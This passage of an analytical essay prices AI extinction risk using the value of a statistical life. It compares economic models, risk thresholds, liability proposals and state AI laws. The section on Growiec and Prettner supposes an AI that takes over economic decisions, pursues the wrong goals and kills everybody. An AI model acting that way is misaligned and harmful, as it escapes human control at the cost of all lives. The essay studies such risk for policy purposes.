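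But the pandemic response implies a much lower value per life than the VSL does. The lost output, 4% of GDP, was about $3,400 a person. If it saved a further 0.3% of the population, it cost about $1.1 million per death prevented, and at that price removing a 1% risk is worth $11,000 rather than $100,000. The victims' ages may explain some of the gap, and nobody knows how many deaths the lost output prevented. Jones grants that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

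Spending on Covid-19 and spending on AI safety also differ in who benefits. Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that a government paying for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everybody, including countries that paid nothing. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of conference slides, objects that Covid-19 had identifiable deaths and well-defined costs of prevention, whereas it is unclear what the money spent on AI would even buy.

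### The model behind the larger figures

Jones then builds a model in which the danger arrives once, after ten years. Until then, people devote a share s of each year's GDP to safety and consume the rest. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it:

risk of extinction = 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93s)

The number 6.93 comes from assuming that spending one year's GDP, or 10% of GDP for ten years, would eliminate half of the removable risk. Each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

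Jones values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times a year's consumption per person. He lowers the multiple to about 120 because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because they discount the future. He gives no weight to future generations and sets θ to 2. Spending is optimal when the last dollar lowers people's utility from consumption by as much as it raises their expected utility from surviving.

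The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the VSL is $5 million and rises to 20.2% if it is $15 million, so tripling the VSL multiplies spending by only 2.4. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level to 29.5%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%, the VSL from between $5 million and $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending from almost the whole possible range. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

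These results have hardly changed since March 2025. The abstract of the published Jones chapter repeats the $100,000 figure and the comparison with Covid-19, and Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, still reports an average just above 8% and zero spending in about a third of cases. Jones ends his August 2025 slides more modestly, saying that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify.

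### Where the linear shortcut goes wrong

Jones also uses a linear approximation for the baseline case. Under it, people would pay 60% of a year's GDP (0.5% × 120) to eliminate the half a percentage point of risk that spending can remove. He subtracts 20 percentage points because safety spending is only partly effective, which leaves 40% of GDP, two and a half times the exact answer.

The shortcut ignores two kinds of curvature. The cost of each further bit of safety rises exponentially with the amount already spent, but the shortcut assumes it rises linearly. The shortcut also assumes a dollar is equally useful however much people have given up. The table shows how the baseline result changes when Jones's equation includes one, both or neither kind of curvature.

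| Cost of further safety | Usefulness of a dollar | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line | Constant | 47% |
| Rises exponentially | Constant | 21% |
| Rises in a straight line | Rises as people give up more (θ = 2) | 22% |
| Rises exponentially | Rises as people give up more (θ = 2) | 15.8% |

The first row is 47% rather than 40% because Jones rounds the 6.93 down to 5 in the shortcut. The declining usefulness of money and the declining returns to safety spending each cut the figure by more than half on their own, and adding the other takes off another five to seven percentage points, so it would be misleading to blame the gap mainly on either one. The declining usefulness of money does matter at this scale, because after giving up 15.8% of their consumption, people value each further dollar about 40% more than they did at the start.

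### Years and decades

The baseline result has a larger problem, which curvature doesn't explain. By Jones's figures, removing the whole half-point of risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so people would be paying about four times what the protection is worth to them.

The August slides confirm this. In them, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, but it costs each person $85,000.

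The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones's equation measures spending in ten-year blocks of output but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to spending. If both are measured in single years, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The 8.1% average from the simulations has the same problem.

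Because the equation multiplies the value of life by the risk, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. After the correction, 15.8% of GDP is therefore the right answer for somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 10% rather than 1%, and 8.3% is the right answer for somebody who puts it at 5%. The two median risk estimates from the survey of AI researchers are 5% and 10%. The case for very heavy spending therefore still holds for people who accept the researchers' estimates, but not for people who think the risk is 1%, unless spending reduces the risk more than Jones assumes.

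In the baseline case, the first $310 billion, or 1% of a year's GDP, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. That is pessimistic for a field on which the whole world spent about $50 million in 2020, according to an estimate quoted in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026).

A rougher calculation by Jones avoids that assumption. If spending 1% more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01% of its value, the best total to spend is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of a year's consumption. Over ten years, that is about 0.18% a year, or $56 billion a year if applied to GDP. This is far below 15.8%, but still about a thousand times the 2020 estimate.

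### A tenth of a point for $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether a set of measures passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

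With fewer than nine billion people alive, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 deaths on average. Preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per death, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used at the time. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit comes only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which reduces it to $646 billion.

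They consider a 0.5-point cut more realistic. Their most favourable calculation also uses a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. The table converts all three cases to dollars per American. The last column shows how the comparison changes with θ at 2 if people had to pay the whole amount from one year's GDP per person. This is the harshest reasonable test of the VSL rule.

| Case | Total benefit | Benefit per American | Benefit ÷ cost, VSL rule | Benefit ÷ cost, θ = 2 |
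|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, cautious values | $646 billion | $1,960 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5-point cut, cautious values | $3.2 trillion | $9,800 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.5-point cut, higher values | $8.05 trillion | $24,400 | 20 | 16 |

Shulman and Thornley use the VSL linearly throughout, but this does not change their conclusion. For people with lifetime resources of $2 million, even the $24,400 figure overstates what they would pay by only about 1%. The measures cost about $1,200 per American, or $120 a year, so they pass the cost-benefit test in every case.

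Applying the same method to a much larger danger would make a difference. They argue that cost-benefit analysis suits a democracy because it tends not to require citizens to pay much more than is in their own interests. But under their most favourable assumptions, the method would value a 50-percentage-point cut in risk at $2.4 million per American, more than the person with $2 million will ever have.

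The estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining thousands of worlds like ours and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the estimate easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. In the cautious case, the measures would need to prevent a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600 to break even.

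The total is also a poor guide to AI by itself, since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. With the same cautious values, that part pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. This threshold is much easier to meet than the one for the whole list, and a person needn't believe that AI is very dangerous to think the spending meets it.

Even low estimates of the risk imply a benefit well above recent spending. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the low probabilities from a 2022 forecasting tournament and a VSL of $7 million. It values removing one hundredth of the catastrophic risk from AI by 2050 at $8.4 billion, or about $300 million a year. If Americans alone paid the whole sum, each would pay about $25, so the VSL rule is safe to use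 here too.

### Paying for a future of rapid growth

Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who maximises humanity's utility from consumption, instead of using a VSL. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year unless AI takes over economic decisions. If it does, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but the AI might also have the wrong goals and kill everybody at once. The authors ask how much of that risk the planner would accept, and what share of consumption the planner would give up every year for ever to remove it.

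With θ at 1 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk. Other growth and discount rates give between 69% and almost 100%. As in the earlier calculation for logarithmic utility, the share given up is 1 − e^(−pv), where p is the risk and v is 20.8. Multiplying p by v instead would give 208% of consumption, which is more than the planner has.

About half of that v comes from the assumption that a safe AI would make people extremely rich. If consumption kept growing by 1.75% a year, and a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in Hall and colleagues' work on Covid-19, the planner would give up 48% of consumption rather than 87.5%. With consumption growing by 30% a year, the eighth that remains after giving up 87.5% would exceed today's entire consumption after about seven years. But nobody could collect the 87.5% today, because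 people would have to live on an eighth of what they have now in the first year.

The risk that the planner would accept depends strongly on θ. For growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk is 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, and conclude that society should develop such an AI only if it is almost completely safe.

Most of that dependence comes from how they set the value of being alive. In their utility function, death is as bad as living at a minimum level of consumption, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. That would fit consumption measured in dollars and a minimum of one dollar a year. With such a low minimum, the value of a year of life becomes implausibly large as θ rises. The table shows the values their assumptions imply, and what the planner would accept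 if a year of life were instead worth six years of today's consumption at every θ.

| θ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk accepted | Risk accepted if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

If the value of life is held constant, raising θ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of about seven, rather than 40,000. A higher θ still makes the gamble less attractive, because extra wealth adds less to well-being. But the conclusion that the planner would reject a risk of even 1% comes mainly from a value of life that no wage study or survey supports. Using a VSL to set the scale of the utility function, rather than multiplying it up, would have improved the estimate.

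Evidence on the VSL can also inform estimates of θ. Lashkari notes that if the VSL rises by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income, the usual model implies a θ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. With θ at 0.7 and growth of 30%, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept any risk short of certain extinction, because the possible gains are infinite. This result is a good reason to distrust the function at extreme levels of wealth. The income figures may also not show how one person's priorities would change as they grew richer, especially if they became a thousand times richer.

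### When AI might also lengthen lives

Jones (2023) asks in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, when people should accept a risk of extinction for faster growth. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, people with logarithmic utility would accept a one-third chance that it kills everyone. If their coefficient of relative risk aversion (θ) is 2 or 3, they would accept a chance of 2% or less.

Lashkari sets out a simple version of the model that gives the same one-third. Each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% risk of extinction. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the growth outweighs it. With logarithmic utility, the multiple rises by 0.1 a year as people get richer. After 40 years it reaches 10, the risk is as bad as the growth is good, and people should stop using AI. By then the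 total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With θ at 2, the multiple rises much faster, and they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

The results change again if AI also cures diseases. Jones finds that even people with a θ of 3 would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved the ordinary death rate. These people value extra years of life much more than extra money.

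A simple example shows why the dollar value of life hardly matters here. Suppose people face a 1% chance of dying each year, discount the future by 1% a year, and get no benefit from AI except a halved death rate. Their remaining life is worth 50 years of wellbeing without AI (1/0.02) and about 67 years with it (1/0.015). They break even at a 25% risk of extinction, because three-quarters of 67 is about 50. Doubling the VSL would double the dollar value of life both with and without AI, so the break-even risk would still be 25%. Without discounting, they would break even at 50%.

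In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further. If medicine developed by AI kept everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. Without it, the average person alive today can expect to live roughly 40 more years. If only expected years of life count, AI would be worth developing at any risk of extinction up to 97% (1 − 40/1,400). Bostrom compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

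The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the average person would accept a risk of 33%. An 80-year-old with ten years left would accept 67%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would accept 25%. An average therefore doesn't show the serious conflict between the old, who have few years to lose, and the young.

These calculations also compare AI now with no AI at all, and leave out the option of waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Jones's model to include growth from other sources and a possible pause for safety work. Allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people give up less by forgoing AI.

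A pause can be worthwhile even though some people would die during it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% today and a year's work would lower it to 18%. The 1% of people who die during that year would lose their chance of a much longer life. Somebody who doesn't yet know whether they will be among them has an 80% chance of that longer life without the pause and an 81.2% chance with it (0.99 × 0.82), so they should wait. Under many assumptions, Bostrom also favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Being willing to accept a high risk is therefore not a reason to run it if a short delay would lower it.

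Jones's and Bostrom's figures both leave out people who aren't alive yet. If those people count, extinction is much worse than each living person losing 40 years, and longer lives for the present generation offset much less of the loss. Growiec and Prettner add that AI might increase other dangers as well as reduce them, for instance by making deadly germs easier to design.

### The estimates compared

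| Estimate | Risk | θ | Source of payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, VSL rule | 1%, all removed | None | Income over 10 to 20 years | $100,000 each |
| Jones, full model | 1%, half of it removable | 2 | GDP for ten years | 15.8% a year, or zero with consistent units |
| Shulman and Thornley | Cut of 0.1 to 0.5 points | None | Government spending over ten years | Worth $1,960 to $24,400 per American, for about $1,200 |
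| Growiec and Prettner | 10%, all removed | 1 | Consumption for ever | 87.5% a year |
| Jones, faster growth | Accepted in return for growth | 1, or 2 to 3 | No payment | 33%, or 2% or less |
| Jones, halved death rate | Accepted in return for longer life | 3 | No payment | 25% |
| Bostrom | Accepted in return for longer life | None | No payment | Up to 97% |

The two studies that rely on a VSL give fairly similar values for safety. Shulman and Thornley's assumptions imply that removing a 1% risk of death ten years ahead is worth between $36,000 and $88,000 per person, and those of Jones's model imply about $68,000.

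They differ far more about the cost of reducing the risk. In Jones's baseline case, lowering it by a tenth of a percentage point costs about $10 trillion of American output. Shulman and Thornley expect the same reduction to cost $400 billion on cautious assumptions and $80 billion on their central ones, although their measures also cover pandemics and nuclear war. Jones's figure is about 25 times the first of these and 125 times the second. All three figures are guesses, and replacing one with another would change the recommended spending more than any plausible change in the VSL would.

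## Using the figure in AI safety thresholds, liability and regulation

A regulator weighing a safety rule, a court setting damages and a company deciding whether to release a model could all price an added extinction risk by multiplying the VSL by the risk and by the number of people who bear it. The table does this for three levels of risk, using a VSL of $10 million. The scaled column instead uses a VSL of 100 to 160 times each country's income per head.

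| Added extinction risk | Price per person at the US VSL | World total at the US VSL | World total, scaled VSL | Americans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $80 billion | $13 billion to $20 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $80 trillion | $13 trillion to $20 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800 trillion | $126 trillion to $202 trillion | $34 trillion |

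When the risk of killing everyone is one in a million, the price can be used in almost any setting. An American regulator could approve a rule that removes the risk if the rule costs less than $3.4 billion, or less than $80 billion if foreign lives count. A government could charge a developer $80 billion for adding the risk, which a few of the largest technology companies could pay. The developer would then go ahead only if it expected to gain more than that. The probability is much less certain than the price. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance that a new kind of system kills everyone, and if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the charge should be a thousand times higher.

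At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the price of $10,000 per person is still nearly right. The person with $2 million from the earlier examples would pay $9,950 to avoid the risk and would want $10,060 to bear it. But the total of $80 trillion is 63% of a year's world output, so it matters who pays. A government could raise the American share, about 1% of American output a year for ten years, through taxes to pay for protection. No company could pay the total in compensation, and the 1.62 billion adults who own about $2,000 each could not pay $10,000 for their own safety.

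Pricing a 1 in 100 risk to everyone at the US VSL gives a total greater than the $563 trillion that the world's households own. Scaling the VSL to income reduces the total to between 22% and 36% of that wealth, but this is still at least a year of world output, and no tax, insurance premium or damages award could raise that much. Compensation is also a problem because everybody bears the risk, so everybody would have a claim, and the money would have to come from the same people.

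The only new money would come from whatever AI adds to the economy. With a VSL of four times lifetime resources and θ at 2, people would accept a 1% risk if AI made them 4.2% richer for the rest of their lives. They would need to be 80% richer to accept a 10% risk, and no gain would persuade them to accept 20%. These figures illustrate the model and hold only if the gains reach everyone. A regulator could use the VSL this way to judge whether a project's benefits are large enough, even where nobody could pay the bill.

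### Fixed limits and cost-benefit analysis

A government could also set a maximum level of risk instead of a price. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which call for stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The definition doesn't include how many people the model would probably harm.

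Companies have changed little in this respect since 2024. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still usually use capability thresholds to decide what risk to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer at 4% for setting a risk tolerance and recommends that it state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of some harms. But whether a model has crossed a threshold remains a "holistic judgment", and the section on accepting risk gives no maximum probability.

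Koessler and colleagues found three ways that regulators in other industries set risk limits. Some look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, and a few do a cost-benefit analysis, but most copy a limit from another industry or country. Many therefore use the same limit for any one person's risk of death, one in a million a year. British nuclear regulators treat a risk below that as broadly acceptable and a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable.

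Copying that limit would be a mistake for extinction risk, because the limit doesn't depend on how many people share the danger. If a nuclear plant has 100,000 neighbours and each faces a risk of one in a million a year, one of them will die every ten years on average. An AI system that exposed everybody to the same risk would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year.

Regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found limits ranging from a yearly probability of 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. If these limits are tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the range for eight billion deaths is 1 in 8 trillion to 1 in 800 quadrillion. Kent's limit for physics experiments, 1 in a quadrillion, falls within that range. No developer could show that a powerful AI system meets any of these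 limits, so in practice they would ban such systems.

The maritime industry is a notable exception in having used cost-benefit analysis to set risk thresholds. Its regulators calculated the benefit per death in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied that ratio to shipping. They used company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. A fixed ratio also repeats the error of multiplying up the VSL. If $10 million of benefit justified one expected death, $40 quadrillion would justify a 50% chance of killing everyone.

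The best argument for a fixed limit is that cost-benefit analysis needs a price for the risk, and a large enough risk may not have one. For somebody with no heirs, the largest risk that money can compensate for is probably between a few per cent and 20%. The median estimates of existential risk in the survey of AI researchers, 5% and 10%, fall within that range. If a developer thinks its system is that dangerous, it can't justify the release by the system's economic value, because many of the people at risk wouldn't accept the danger for any share of that value.

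The usual reply is that a risk limit only hides the trade-off. Whoever sets it still has to decide how much benefit to give up for safety, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Suppose the limit on the chance of killing everyone is one in a million, and a developer has to spend $1 trillion to get its system down from two in a million. With eight billion people alive, that comes to $125 million for each expected death prevented. If the limit is instead 1 in 1,000, a developer exactly at the limit can turn down a $1 billion measure that would halve the risk, even though it would prevent four million expected deaths at $250 each.

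The reply is sound, but it supports combining the two methods rather than dropping the limit. Many industries already forbid an activity if its risk is above an upper limit, whatever it would cost to make it safer. Below that limit, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost "grossly disproportionate" amounts for the safety they buy. The VSL works well in this lower range. A measure that removes a one-in-a-million extinction risk is worth about $80 billion, so a developer would have to adopt it unless it cost far more than that. Critics say this approach is vague and makes firms too cautious. Putting a number on the benefit addresses only the vagueness.

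The upper limit should also cover all developers together over a period of years. A limit of one in a million for each release would permit a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 after a thousand releases. Measuring each new model's risk against that of models already on the market makes this problem worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers already measure added risk from inconsistent starting points.

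Each of these limits is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, not to decide a release by itself, and then relying mainly on tests of what the model can do. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to choose the risk threshold.

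### Damages that nobody could collect

Tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, could in principle put a price on AI risk without a regulator. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. But no one could sue after human extinction, and the threat of damages weakens even for much smaller disasters.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil describes an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even greater. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion and the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is $10 billion. The company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth of the harm.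 If the accident would kill everyone, the expected harm is 8,000 times larger, but the company's expected loss is still $500 million.

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that when a company causes a smaller accident it can pay for, courts should add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. The extra sum would reflect the risk of catastrophe that the company ran.

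The size of the award depends on how likely the smaller accident was. If a system carries a one-in-a-million extinction risk, the company should expect to pay $80 billion for it. If an accident that could lead to a lawsuit had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the award would have to be ten times as large, or $800 billion, to have the same effect. The table illustrates the award for different chances, but the calculation is not Weil's.

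| Chance of a smaller accident | Award for an extinction risk of 1 in a million | Award for an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $160 billion | $160 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $800 billion | $800 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $8 trillion | $8 quadrillion |

The company in the example could pay only the award in the top left. Punitive damages can therefore cover the full price of an extinction risk only if the risk is very small and warning accidents are common. Damages that fall short could still do a lot of good by raising the company's expected loss. A company worth $500 billion with a 1 in 10 chance of losing everything has an expected loss of $50 billion, a hundred times its expected loss without the punitive award.

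Companies might work on preventing small accidents and neglect the large ones. Weil accepts this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal. He would tie the size of the award closely to how much preventing the accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. That is sensible, but a court would have to judge how a precaution against one kind of failure would affect a disaster that has never happened.

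American law would have to change first. Weil identifies two obstacles: victims must prove the company was negligent, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. He would apply strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Courts already apply it to people who blast with dynamite or keep wild animals.

Weil would also make insurance compulsory. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), he proposed requiring more cover as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. Insurance provides money for victims and makes the developer pay now for a distant risk. If a developer must carry $100 billion of cover and the yearly chance of a full claim is 1 in 1,000, the premium would be at least $100 million a year. An insurer with that much at stake would want to inspect the developer's safety work.

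The risk of extinction adds nothing to a liability insurance premium, because the insurer would never have to pay the claim. The same is true of any loss above the policy limit. Compulsory insurance therefore helps with accidents that kill hundreds or thousands of people, but punitive damages or a tax would have to address the risk of extinction.

Officials could tax the risk before any accident happened, but they would have to estimate its probability, whereas a court ruling after an accident would at least know how one system had failed. Neither officials nor a court could collect more than the company owns.

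Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He has a strong case for accidents a company can pay for. But for an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 or more, the sums in the table support his opponents, because no award could make a company pay for the harm and only a rule could stop it from taking the risk.

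### How courts received the value of a statistical life

American courts have already had to decide whether an expert may turn the price of a small risk into the value of a whole life. Besides lost earnings, some courts award "hedonic damages" for the pleasures of living that an injured or dead person has lost. Such claims go back to the mid-nineteenth century. In the 1980s, economists began using VSL estimates to testify about the amount.

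Frankel and Linke (1991), in *The Value of Life and Hedonic Damages*, give the example of a thousand workers who each accept an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death for $2,000 a year. Together they receive $2 million for the one death they can expect, but it does not follow that any of them values their own life at $2 million. That conclusion assumes people want the same amount per unit of risk all the way up to certain death, and Frankel and Linke found no evidence for this.

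They conclude that the VSL suits decisions about groups, such as whether to adopt a safety rule, but is irrelevant to what one victim has lost. They allow one "uneasy" way around this, in which an expert could admit that nobody knows what the victim's life was worth to the victim and offer the group's figure as the best guide available. A jury might still do better with that figure than with no guide.

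Courts were divided. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1985), a federal judge in Illinois admitted the economist Stanley Smith's testimony and thought it had helped the jury. The court reasoned that uncertainty about the size of a loss, unlike uncertainty about who caused it, does not prevent a victim from recovering damages. In *Mercado v. Ahmed* (1991), another federal judge in Illinois excluded similar testimony, warning that "pseudo-science" endangers justice and asking for proof that the method was reliable. A federal appeals court upheld that decision the following year.

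Smith, the plaintiff's expert in *Mercado*, said at the time that courts in 13 states had allowed such testimony and courts in only three had rejected it. A defence lawyer in the case counted nine rejections in Illinois alone. Both had an interest in the result, and their counts are more than thirty years old. The judge in *Mercado* was concerned mainly with whether economists agreed on the method and the estimates, so the decision only indirectly supports the argument about large risks.

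The VSL is better suited to court awards when their purpose is to deter. An employer who has to pay $2 million for the one expected death will expect to pay $2,000 for each worker exposed, which is what each worker wanted for accepting the risk. The award therefore gives the right incentive, even though nobody would agree to die for $2 million. If the employer exposed people to a larger risk, the award has to be higher. The person with $2 million would want $2.5 million to bear a 10% risk, so the employer would have to pay $25 million for each death. No award is large enough if the risk is 1 in 6 or more.

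Frankel and Linke also quote the economist Havrilesky, who argued in 1990 that, deterrence aside, awards should seldom exceed the victim's future income minus what they need to subsist. That limit is close to the gunpoint value, which Hugonnier and colleagues later estimated at $251,000 for the average American. An award of that size would be far too small to make companies careful.

### Deaths and dollars in legal definitions

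Some AI laws put a number of deaths next to a sum of money, and a reader could divide one by the other to get a price per life. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

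New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI was still applying that version to Astra in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

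Earlier versions of both laws set the threshold at 100 people. An analysis for the California Assembly gives that number for a draft of SB 53, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives it for the bill that New York's legislature first passed.

| Definition | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage | Damage ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
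| SB 53 and the RAISE Act now | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

The $10 million ratio's close resemblance to an official VSL is almost certainly a coincidence. Legislators later halved the number of people and kept the dollar amount the same, which doubled the ratio, and nobody suggests that they now thought a life was worth twice as much. OpenAI uses two of the ratios. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets the standard at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, and warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The $100 million ratio is also very imprecise. It comes from dividing $200 billion by 2,000 people, but the same wording would fit anything from about $22 million to $450 million.

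The definitions would not work as prices even if the numbers were exact. Either enough deaths or enough damage meets the definition, but the two are not added together. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed $999 million of property would meet neither test, although at $20 million a person it would amount to almost $2 billion of harm. The definitions also count a serious injury the same as a death, which no estimate of the VSL would support.

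Multiplying the $20 million ratio by eight billion people gives $160 quadrillion, and multiplying OpenAI's gives $800 quadrillion. These are two and ten times the impossible total from the VSL. Legislators chose the threshold numbers to decide which dangers a developer has to assess and report, and for that purpose an incident that kills 51 people counts the same as one that kills everyone.
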